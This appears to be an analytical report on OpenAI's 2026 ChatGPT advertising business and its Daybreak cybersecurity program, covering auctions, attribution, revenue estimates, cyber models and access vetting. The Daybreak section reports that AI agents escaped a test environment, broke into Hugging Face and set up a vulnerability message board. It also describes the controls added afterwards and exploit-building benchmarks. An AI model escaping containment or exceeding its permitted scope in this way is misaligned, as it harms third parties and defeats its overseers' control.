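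Under this rule, OpenAI also earns more when several good ads compete. If the showrooms had not taken part, Alder's price would have fallen to $1.00 (0.90 / 0.9), unless OpenAI set a minimum. OpenAI therefore has two reasons to bring in buyers through Magnite and PubMatic, since extra bidders fill empty space and raise the price of space it could already sell.

### What advertisers pay for

Under the original pricing by views, Alder would have paid even if nobody clicked. OpenAI introduced cost-per-click bidding in May, along with Ads Manager, and now recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. About 0.91% of views led to a click in May, according to The State of Brand, which cites Adweek. At that rate, the launch price of $60 per thousand views works out to about $6.60 a click. Prices seem to have fallen by at least about a quarter since the launch, and probably by more, because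 the recommended figures are maximum bids and the winner often pays less.

The State of Brand puts the click rate for Google search ads at roughly 6.4%, about seven times the rate for ChatGPT ads. Part of the difference arises because people use a search engine to find a page to visit, while ChatGPT often gives them what they need without a click. The low rate does little direct harm to advertisers who pay by the click, but at the same price per click, OpenAI would earn about a seventh as much as Google from each view.

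Advertisers can also have the system optimize for conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups. In August OpenAI said that cost-per-click and "outcome-optimized" bidding together accounted for most campaigns. If Alder optimizes for purchases but is billed by the click, the system looks for people who are likely to buy, but Alder still pays for every valid click, including those from people who buy nothing. OpenAI also offers other billing options to some advertisers.

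### Which data goes in and what comes back

The ad system always uses the current conversation. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also draw on what OpenAI calls the user's "broader ChatGPT experience". This vague phrase could cover saved memories. During the test phase, OpenAI specifically named past chats and past interactions with ads. With personalization on, someone who planned a kitchen in March could see Alder's ad in June while asking about paint, whereas without it the ad would have to be relevant to the conversation about paint.

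Advertisers can add their own information through OpenAI's geographic targeting, product feeds and custom audiences. On other platforms, custom audiences are usually lists of existing customers that an advertiser uploads to reach or exclude them.

An independent audit found that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If that held across the whole range, an account at $100,000 would have about 64% lower odds than one at $50,000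 (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

The audit measured who received ads but cannot show why. The pattern could arise even if OpenAI does not use income, because advertisers may target particular places or bid more for some audiences. The pattern is unwelcome for a company selling expensive goods, which would pay to reach people with less money to spend. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), by three of the audit's researchers, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, discusses who sees the ads.

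In return, Ads Manager gives Alder totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions, plus its click rate and average prices. But Alder can still learn something about individuals who click. If it uses a separate link for its ad about cheap renovations, it can guess that anyone who arrives through that link was discussing a tight budget. The guess may be wrong, because context hints match loosely.

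In October, the advertising company StackAdapt began letting brands show further ads, on websites and internet-connected televisions, to people who had seen their ads in ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*). This requires some company in the chain to match the ChatGPT ad view to a person, household or device. OpenAI says that advertisers receive aggregate data, which can be true if advertisers can't see the matching. Rijo points out that the companies have not explained how or where it happens.

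### Crediting a sale to an ad

OpenAI has two tools for connecting ads with sales. The Pixel is code on the advertiser's website that runs in the visitor's browser and reports actions such as purchases. With the Conversions API, the advertiser's server sends the report, which helps when the browser blocks the Pixel or the sale happens later by telephone.

Suppose the user clicks Alder's ad, looks at some doors and leaves. Four days later she types in Alder's web address and spends $2,400. Alder's server reports the purchase, OpenAI's system matches it to the click, and Ads Manager counts a conversion. This doesn't establish that the ad caused the purchase, because she was already planning to change her doors and might have found Alder through a search engine or a neighbour.

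Optimization can make this problem worse. OpenAI uses conversion reports to choose better audiences for ads as well as to measure results. A system that learns to find likely buyers will also find people who would have bought anyway, and their purchases count the same as purchases the ads caused.

An experiment can separate the two groups. Alder could advertise in some cities and not in others with similar past sales. Suppose it spends $5,000 a week on ads, and Ads Manager credits them with $15,000 of weekly sales, a threefold return on ad spend. Before the campaign, weekly door sales were $100,000 in each set of cities. During it, they rise to $108,000 in the cities with ads and $103,000 in the others. The ads therefore caused about $5,000 of sales a week, a third of what Ads Manager credited to them.

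Even a true threefold return leaves Alder with little profit once it pays to make the doors. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, $15,000 of sales leaves $6,000, or $1,000 after paying $5,000 for the ads. If the ads caused only $5,000 of extra sales, Alder keeps $2,000 and loses $3,000 after paying for them. Alder breaks even if the ads caused $12,500 of the $15,000, or 83%.

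### What advertisers have got for their money

Much of the early feedback was negative. On 12 August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT delivered traffic and clicks at a reasonable rate, but that "the problem came after the click". Later that month, agencies complained on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

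Complaints on LinkedIn are weak evidence, since people with bad results have more reason to post and their clients may have run small or badly designed campaigns. The pattern of clicks without sales is more informative. One would expect it from a new system that has plenty of data about clicks but little about purchases, since an ad on the wrong topic can still attract curious people. Miscounting may also explain a small part of the problem. OpenAI warns that its review software visits advertisers' pages and that outside analytics tools may record those visits as paid traffic. OpenAI does not charge for these visits, but they would make the share of visitors who buy look lower than it is.

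On 31 August OpenAI gave two examples of successful advertising on ChatGPT. An online retailer had achieved a threefold return on ad spend over 28 days, and a technology partner reported that more than 80% of the traffic from its ChatGPT ads came from new customers. OpenAI named neither company, and it had tens of thousands of advertisers to choose from. If only 1% of 20,000 advertisers had achieved a threefold return, OpenAI would still have had 200 such cases, so one good result is compatible with the agencies' complaints. The threefold return is a credited figure like the one in Ads Manager, and readers cannot tell whether the campaign made money without knowing the retailer's profit margin.

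The figure for new customers measures traffic, and a new visitor may leave without buying anything. It suggests that the ads reach beyond a shop's existing customers, who are the most likely to buy without an ad. But measurement software can mistake an existing customer on a new phone for a new one.

In October OpenAI named some of its advertisers, as summarised in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At the leather goods brand Portland Leather, 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new, according to the measurement company Triple Whale. Another measurement company, DV Rockerbox, found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. This comparison is more useful than a return on its own because it compares the ads with something the company already buys. But the share of credited customers who would have come anyway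 may differ between the two channels.

The best evidence concerns Dose, a wellness brand. The measurement company WorkMagic found a statistically significant lift in Dose's sales, and 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. WorkMagic is one of three companies exploring regional experiments with OpenAI, like the one with Alder's cities. A significant lift means the ads probably caused some purchases, which neither the retailer's threefold return nor the WeightWatchers comparison can establish. Whether the ads paid for themselves depends on the size of the lift and the campaign's cost. All of these measurement companies are OpenAI's partners, and OpenAI selected the results, so the evidence is not fully independent.

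To address concerns about where ads appear, OpenAI now lets qualifying advertisers list negative phrases that keep their ads out of certain conversations. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which check the content around online ads, are working with OpenAI on pilots to evaluate its safeguards. These measures may protect brands from embarrassing placements, but they will do less to prevent ads that are harmless but irrelevant.

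Rising spending doesn't prove good returns either. AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* describes Ads Manager, click pricing and the Pixel as basic features that make advertisers comfortable enough to test a new service. Many companies have reason to test this one early. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the research firm eMarketer expects AI search to grow from 0.7% of American search advertising to 13.6% in 2029. A company that believes the forecast may accept losses now to learn how the ads work. The share of advertisers who come back after their first campaign and spend more would be better evidence of good returns.

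The holiday season has not settled the matter, because Friar's figure for Cyber Monday measures what advertisers paid OpenAI, not what they earned. Returns credited to ads in those weeks will also need more caution than usual. Many people in late November have already decided to buy and are waiting for a discount, so an ad can get credit for a sale that the discount would have produced without it.

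## Advertising revenue from $100 million to $3 billion a year

In March 2026, OpenAI put the annual pace of its ad sales at just over $100 million. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT Ads had reached $1 billion a year. In the first days of December, Friar said the pace had been $2 billion ahead of the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, EconoTimes reported.

| Date | Annualized run rate | Who disclosed it | Period behind the figure |
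|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | more than $100 million | a spokesperson, to Reuters | unknown |
| 31 August | $1 billion | OpenAI, in a company post | unknown |
| November, before the holidays | $2 billion | Friar | unknown |
| 30 November | $3 billion | Friar | one day |

The run rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, according to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), so the $2 billion figure probably dates from November. The run rate had doubled about every seven weeks between March and August, and the next doubling took roughly nine to eleven weeks. Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms but sped up in dollars. The run rate rose by about $170 million a month from March to August and by $400 million or more a month from September to November.

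All four figures come from OpenAI, which chose when to release them and has investors to persuade. Friar said at a San Francisco AI event that investors ask her most about trust and about how OpenAI will make money, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). She was optimistic about earning revenue from the company's many free users and promoted the ad platform. The figures are unlikely to be false, since a company preparing to sell shares would take a serious legal risk by inventing them. But an accurate run rate can still overstate typical revenue if the company measures it on an unusually good day.

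### The Cyber Monday figure

According to iProUP, Friar said the $3 billion figure extrapolates from one day's sales and cautioned that Cyber Monday is an exceptional date for retailers. She said it was too early to know whether the pace would last. EconoTimes also links the figure to the Cyber Monday spike but does not give the period behind it.

An annualized pace of $3 billion is $8.2 million a day (3,000 / 365), and a pace of $2 billion is $5.5 million a day. OpenAI could therefore move from the lower pace to the higher one with about $2.7 million of extra sales on 30 November. If those extra sales stopped the next day, they would have added only $2.7 million to revenue, rather than $1 billion a year.

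Some of the increase was probably ordinary growth. If the run rate reached $2 billion on 15 November and kept growing at the percentage rate of the previous eleven weeks, it would have been about $2.3 billion on 30 November without any holiday shopping. Cyber Monday would then account for the other $0.7 billion of the run rate, or about $1.9 million of sales on the day. At the same growth rate, OpenAI would reach $3 billion on an ordinary day around the end of December.

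That projection is unreliable because retailers usually cut their advertising in January. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* warned at the time of the August announcement that a run rate is not much help for companies whose revenue fluctuates during the year. Average daily revenue in February 2027 would be a much better guide to the size of the business than revenue on any day in November.

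### More countries, more advertisers and lower prices

OpenAI started with one country and quickly added others. In June, Semafor listed seven test markets: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Brazil and Mexico were due within weeks, and India later. ChatGPT's ads then expanded to 31 European markets, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. Without India, these add up to 40, close to the "over 40 countries" OpenAI reported on 31 August.

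EconoTimes instead gives 89 countries for August, but it probably attached a later count to the earlier milestone, because iProUP gives 89 as the number of markets in December. Going by OpenAI's own post, which is the better source for August, the number of countries roughly doubled during the autumn. OpenAI also announced in the post that businesses across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could start buying ads through Ads Manager later that day, which may have begun the increase.

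The number of countries is a poor guide to revenue, since one large, rich market can bring in more than dozens of small ones. OpenAI said in August that advertisers outside the United States accounted for a growing share of revenue, but did not say how large that share was.

The number of advertisers grew faster than revenue. OpenAI had more than 600 in March, thousands in June and tens of thousands in August. By December more than 100,000 had used the service, according to company data cited by iProUP. Between March and November the revenue run rate rose about twentyfold while the number of advertisers rose more than 160-fold, so annualized revenue per advertiser fell from about $167,000 to about $20,000. The average for active advertisers would be higher if the 100,000 includes businesses that tried the ads once and left.

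One would expect a broad base of advertisers after OpenAI opened Ads Manager to small businesses in May. This makes OpenAI less dependent on any one customer. But small businesses can also leave easily if the ads are not profitable, and OpenAI has not said how many stay.

Ad prices fell while sales grew. The price of a thousand views dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described further efforts to attract advertisers, including many new products and tools.

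These prices give a rough idea of how many more ads OpenAI had to show. At $60 per thousand views, $100 million a year pays for about 1.7 billion views. At $25, $1 billion a year pays for 40 billion, so a tenfold rise in revenue would have required about 24 times as many views. The $25 price is only an approximation because most campaigns in August used click or outcome bidding, but it is close to the $27 per thousand views implied by a $3 click at May's click rate of 0.91%.

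OpenAI may have had to lower its prices. Advertisers complained in the spring about high costs and a slow rollout, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, which cites CNBC. OpenAI also had plenty of unused space to sell. Forty billion views a year is about 770 million a week, less than one for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users.

### Advertising's share of revenue

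OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. Advertising made up 4% of that at the pre-holiday pace of $2 billion and 6% at the Cyber Monday pace of $3 billion. The 4% figure is fairer because the 6% compares one exceptional day of advertising with a total that may cover a longer period.

Advertising's share of OpenAI's total run rate has still grown quickly, from less than 0.5% in March. At the end of August it was 2.4%, or $1 billion of about $42 billion, if the total grew by a steady percentage from about $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. Advertising kept growing in October and November while the total stayed flat. It probably added $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion to the run rate in those two months, which is small enough to be lost when the Journal's sources rounded the total to "about $50 billion".

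OpenAI still relies far less on advertising than the companies whose business model it has adopted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, according to The Daily Upside.

### An estimate of ad revenue for 2026

OpenAI has not published how much advertising revenue it actually earned in 2026. The following estimate is neither OpenAI's nor an analyst's. It comes from joining up the four disclosed run rates, on these assumptions:

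- The run rate was zero on 9 February, when the test began, and rose evenly to $100 million on 26 March.
- It reached $1 billion on 31 August and $2 billion on 15 November. The second date is a guess.
- Between those dates it grew either by a steady percentage, which gives the lower figures below, or by a steady dollar amount, which gives the higher ones.
- From 15 November it stayed at $2 billion until the end of the year (the lower figure), or stayed there until 30 November and then ran at $3 billion throughout December (the higher one).

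| Period | Average run rate | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | $0.05 billion | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | $0.39–0.55 billion | $169–238 million |
| 31 August to 15 November | $1.44–1.50 billion | $300–312 million |
| 15 November to 31 December | $2.0–2.7 billion | $252–337 million |
| Whole year | | $727–893 million |

Revenue for each period is the average run rate multiplied by the number of days and divided by 365. For example, the period from 26 March to 31 August has 158 days, so an average run rate of $0.55 billion gives revenue of $238 million.

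Advertising therefore brought in roughly $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion in 2026, or 2% to 3% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects for the year. Changing the guessed date on which the run rate reached $2 billion to 1 November would add only about $20 million. The estimate could be too high by more than that if the earlier run rates also came from unusually good days. It could be too low if underlying growth continued on top of holiday demand and pushed December above the higher scenario.

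AdClarity estimated that advertisers spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT ads in October, according to iProUP. That is much less than the roughly $130 million we get by interpolating between OpenAI's own run rates. It is also less than the $85 million that October would have produced at August's pace, so if the estimate were complete, the business would have shrunk since August. AdClarity probably misses some of the spending, and iProUP cautions that the estimate does not represent OpenAI's global revenue.

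### The targets for 2026 and 2030

In April a source familiar with OpenAI's presentations to investors told Axios that the company expected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030 (*Scoop*, 2026).

Later reports worded the first target in different ways. The Daily Upside wrote that OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from ads "this year", while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) called it a target for ad revenue "by the end of the year". The second wording could describe a run rate in December, which would favor OpenAI, whose run rate passed $2.5 billion on Cyber Monday, at least for a day.

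But the original report supports the stricter reading, because it says that OpenAI expected to "generate" the money in 2026 and lists the figure first in a series of annual revenues. eMarketer uses both readings. Its headline says that the $1 billion run rate brought the target closer, while its principal analyst, Nate Elliot, treats the target as revenue for the year and called it "all but impossible" to meet.

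Elliot was almost certainly right. By the estimate above, OpenAI earned between 29% and 36% of its target. It had collected about $0.6 billion by the end of November, so to reach the target it needed about $1.9 billion more in December. That is over $60 million a day, more than seven times what it earned on Cyber Monday.

The shortfall makes the 2027 target of $11 billion much harder to reach. OpenAI's forecast implied that ad revenue would grow 4.4-fold that year, but from a base of about $0.8 billion, it has to grow almost 14-fold. If ad revenue on every day of 2027 matched Cyber Monday's, the total would be $3 billion, 27% of the target.

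Whether the ad business seems on track for 2030 depends partly on the growth path used for comparison. Digiday calculated that going from $1 billion to $100 billion in about four years requires growth of 216% a year, which means $3.16 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028 and $31.6 billion in 2029. The business is doing well by that standard, since it touched $3 billion before 2027 began. But OpenAI promised investors much faster early growth, and revenue that followed Digiday's path would fall 71% short of the 2027 forecast.

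OpenAI's forecast for 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users and a share of an ad market dominated by Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, Axios reported. The forecast $100 billion would be about $36 a year per weekly user, compared with about $2 at the pre-holiday pace. The number of users would less than triple, so OpenAI would also need to earn about 18 times as much advertising revenue from each.

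At $25 per thousand views, earning $36 a year from each weekly user would take about 1,450 ads per user, or four a day. That average includes people who pay for a version without ads and those who open ChatGPT once a week. OpenAI could show fewer ads if it charged more for each. Higher prices could be justified because people often tell a chatbot exactly what they want, while Google and Meta have to infer much of it, but so far prices have fallen.

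eMarketer is far more pessimistic. It forecasts that advertisers will spend $5.41 billion on all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. Even if OpenAI won every dollar of that, it would need almost $95 billion from other countries. The forecast may well be too low, since OpenAI's worldwide pace on Cyber Monday was already more than half of it. But it could be wrong by a factor of five and still leave OpenAI dependent on other countries for most of the $100 billion.

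### The comparison with early Google and Facebook

OpenAI's first year of advertising looks much better when compared with the first years of Google and Facebook, the companies it hopes to emulate. *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) reports that, adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, and Facebook earned $80 million in the first year of advertising in its News Feed.

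Battelle estimated in early September that OpenAI would earn about $500 million from ads in its first full year, which looks too low after the autumn's growth. An estimate of $700 million to $900 million is four to five times Google's figure and nine to eleven times Facebook's, although it covers less than eleven months of ads.

Battelle calculated that if OpenAI's ad revenue grew as fast as Google's did over Google's first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of OpenAI's projections. He seems to mean the fifth year alone, in which case OpenAI would earn about $33 billion instead of the projected $100 billion. Starting from $0.8 billion instead of his $500 million would raise the fifth-year figure to about $53 billion.

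Battelle also doubts that OpenAI can grow the way Google did. Companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital advertising in 2001 and about 6% in 2006, when Facebook launched its News Feed. Over the next decade Google and Facebook gained from a huge shift of money from print and television to the internet. Digital advertising now takes more than 70% of all ad spending, so OpenAI cannot count on another shift of that size.

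A mature market helps a newcomer at first. Companies already have online ad budgets, staff who know how to bid for clicks, and software that can add ChatGPT as another place to buy ads. Google had to persuade many of its early customers that online ads worked. When OpenAI started selling ads, it also already had an audience of a size that Google and Facebook took years to build. These advantages help explain its fast first year, but most give a company only a one-time gain.

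Most further growth will have to come from money that advertisers now spend elsewhere. Google and Meta receive more than half of digital ad spending, and together with Amazon and Apple they receive 63%, according to Battelle. All four have more data, money and advertising experience than OpenAI and will defend their business. OpenAI's goal of $100 billion by 2030 is about half of Meta's current ad revenue, according to Semafor.

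## Daybreak: the cybersecurity products and who may use them

The other business in OpenAI's December reply, Daybreak, sells help finding and repairing weaknesses in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal private records. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes it. Defenders look for vulnerabilities, sometimes build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and then write patches. Attackers also do the first two, so a model that is good at defence is useful for attack. A business therefore has to apply for the strongest Daybreak models, whereas it can buy ChatGPT ads without speaking to anyone at OpenAI.

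OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May 2026, three months after the first ads appeared in ChatGPT. The date comes from OpenAI's launch post, which Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reproduces. Turner (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, gives 12 May. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives June, probably because OpenAI announced a large expansion on 22 June.

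According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026), Daybreak launched with three versions of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's main model. The ordinary version kept its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use a less restricted version for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists with an organisation's permission to test its defences by attacking them. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, the launch partners included Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Oracle, and companies could ask OpenAI to scan their software.

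### What Daybreak took over

Much of this existed before May. OpenAI had released Codex Security, which looks for flaws in code, as a research preview in March. A program called Trusted Access for Cyber already gave selected organisations fuller use of certain models. The first GPT Cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April, according to *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026). Daybreak put these tools and the partners under one name.

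OpenAI had prepared for such a program since at least the end of 2025, when its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% three months later. The company said it would plan for further gains.

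### The four parts

The GPT Cyber models are versions of OpenAI's general models with extra training for security work. This training makes them better at tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, and less likely to refuse requests that could help attackers as well as defenders.

Codex Security is a tool for software developers that works within Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It can check a whole codebase, part of one or a single change. It can also take reports from other scanners or outside researchers, separate real flaws from false alarms and propose patches. OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), argues that patching is now the bottleneck because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

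The partner network consists of security companies and consultancies, such as Palo Alto Networks, Accenture and IBM, that build OpenAI's models into what they sell. Under the June terms, only the partner could use the model directly, though its customers benefited from it. In August, OpenAI widened the program to bring its frontier cyber models to partners (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

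Patch the Planet serves open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. OpenAI founded it with the security firm Trail of Bits and pays researchers to work with the people who maintain the code. Maintainer teams are often too small to read thousands of machine-written reports, many of them wrong. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which OpenAI cites, found that in 94% of the widely used projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Patch the Planet's researchers therefore check each finding and remove duplicates before the maintainers see them. Early participants included Python, the programming language, and cURL, a tool for transferring data.

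### One flaw from discovery to repair

*Daybreak*, OpenAI's product page for the program, describes a loop of six steps: inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove. Suppose Alder Doors, the fictional company from the ad auction example, writes the software for its own online shop. Customers can view their invoices there, but a programmer forgot to make one page check that an invoice belongs to the person asking for it. The details below are invented, but the division of work follows OpenAI's description of Codex Security.

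*Inventory.* Alder's engineers choose which code to scan. Codex Security reads it and drafts a threat model, a description of what the shop has to protect and from whom. The engineers correct the draft, for example by adding that invoices contain home addresses.

*Discover.* The model traces what happens when a customer asks for an invoice and finds that one page lacks a check that similar pages have. It flags that page and 39 other suspicious places in the code.

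*Validate.* The model checks whether an outsider could reach each of these places and gathers evidence in a controlled copy of the shop, where it can do no damage. If it finds that 30 of the 40 are harmless, and an engineer would have needed an hour to rule out each one, Alder saves 30 hours. The saving depends on the model being right, since a real flaw it dismisses may get no further attention.

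*Assign.* Codex Security reports the severity of the invoice flaw, its location and the evidence, and can send the report to Alder's issue tracker. A manager decides who will deal with the flaw and how soon.

*Remediate.* The model writes a patch that adds the missing check. A developer reads it and decides whether to apply it. This review matters because the model may have no information about the accountant, who needs to see every invoice, and a patch that keeps strangers out might lock the accountant out too.

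In the *prove* step, the model repeats its earlier test on the patched copy to confirm that the page now blocks strangers, and runs Alder's other tests to check that the shop still works. Alder then decides when to update the live site and whether to tell its customers about the flaw.

OpenAI runs a similar operation on its own systems. *Defense Factory* reports that in a recent sprint, the company assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws using its newest cyber models. It cautions that a fix may not have been independently verified even if the finding is recorded as complete. The number of people suggests that the process is still far from automatic, at least in a company as large as OpenAI.

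### Releases since March

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Codex Security | users of a research preview |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | approved defenders |
| 11 May | Daybreak, with a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | approved specialists, for the Cyber model |
| 22 June | full GPT-5.5-Cyber, partner program, Patch the Planet | verified defenders, for the Cyber model |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Blue and Red access tiers | approved applicants |
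| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | a few Red customers at first |
| 12 November | Daybreak Red Team and Daybreak Defense Factory | selected customers, for Red Team |

GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model in eight months. OpenAI said it would extend access to all Red customers in the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

The two products released a week later package the models for specific jobs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Red access tier, tests web applications. One agent coordinates the test, others examine the code and check whether suspected flaws are real, and reviewing agents check their results. The agents can then test the patches. Daybreak Defense Factory prepares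 patches for developers to examine, to help shrink the backlog of known flaws. It has the same name as the operation OpenAI built for itself.

It is unclear whether the new model family that OpenAI mentioned to the Journal in December would continue the GPT Cyber series or replace it.

### How users get access

In its ordinary products, OpenAI limits dangerous cybersecurity work by training the model to refuse some requests and by using separate safeguards to screen requests before or after they reach the model. The two access tiers loosen different limits, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains.

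Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that block legitimate defensive work but leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI recommends it to most defenders, for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to the GPT Cyber models, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less. It is for people who research vulnerabilities, verify that flaws are exploitable or test an organisation's defences with its permission.

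OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, all of which could serve an attacker.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI built this test from requests that only Red customers should need, so Blue's very low score does not show how much it helps with reviewing code or studying malware. The test also measures willingness rather than skill, since a model can complete a request badly. More than four in ten requests failed even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialist model, which explains why security researchers who had passed OpenAI's checks complained of persistent refusals.

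Both tiers require an application. OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity, asks for legal attestations, restricts what the applicant may do and monitors use. Since 1 September individual users have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. OpenAI needs the monitoring because identity checks cannot guarantee how users will behave.

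### The argument over restriction

The case for vetting grew stronger as the models improved. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a system for rating dangerous capabilities. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the top level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the general model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, had already reached Critical, and OpenAI limited what ordinary users could do with it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). One careless approval can lead to a lot of harm, because a single user can run many copies of such a model at once. Anthropic and Google also reserve their least restricted cyber models for vetted users.

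Vetting does little to prevent a second danger, that an agent working for an honest user goes further than the user intended. This happened in the summer, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two OpenAI employees later said at a security conference that the agents had set up a message board for information about vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the break-in.

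OpenAI has since added controls on the agents themselves. It urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the newest model to stay within the scope researchers set. Daybreak Red Team runs in isolated environments, where a system called Guardian checks that the agents keep to their permitted targets. These measures probably matter as much as the identity checks, since most approved users presumably mean no harm.

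The main objection to restricting access is that it leaves out defenders who need help. A bank has lawyers to handle an application and a security team that can describe its authorised work. A town's water company or a two-person software firm may have neither, though criminals can attack it with the same tools. OpenAI made much the same point in June, writing that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

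The objection is stronger if OpenAI is right about the threat. The company argues that defenders have a head start because attackers mostly have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are less capable than the best closed ones. It expects this gap to narrow. A small firm that gets access only after attackers have caught up gains nothing from the restriction.

To get around the problem, small defenders can run Codex Security on code they own or buy a partner's product, which doesn't require direct access to the model. OpenAI says the general model with defensive access is the right starting point for most of them. Maintainers of important open-source software can get help through Patch the Planet, and the $1 billion in Daybreak credits that OpenAI promised in September should help with cost. Anyone who needs direct access to a GPT Cyber model still has to apply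 for Red access.

The restriction seems justified for the Red models and harder to defend for routine defensive work. Few small firms need to build exploits, and those that do can hire a specialist. Far more need to check their own code, and refusing them access does more harm while approving them carries less risk. OpenAI's tiers broadly follow this distinction, but Blue also requires an application, and OpenAI did not say in its August announcement how many people had applied or how many it had turned away. Those figures would show how often vetting excludes legitimate defenders. They would also help investors, because OpenAI gives up a customer each time it rejects an applicant.

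### Test results

Most of the published test scores come from OpenAI. In June it compared GPT-5.5-Cyber with the ordinary GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks:

- On CyberGym, which asks an agent to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the Cyber model scored 85.6% and the ordinary one 81.8%.
- On ExploitGym, which asks an agent to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, the scores were 39.5% and 25.95%.
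- On SEC-bench Pro, which asks an agent to find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them, they were 69.8% and 63.1%.

The ordinary model was already close to the specialist model at reproducing known flaws. The specialist model's largest gain, nearly 14 percentage points, was in building exploits. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access remains tightly controlled because this is the skill most useful to attackers.

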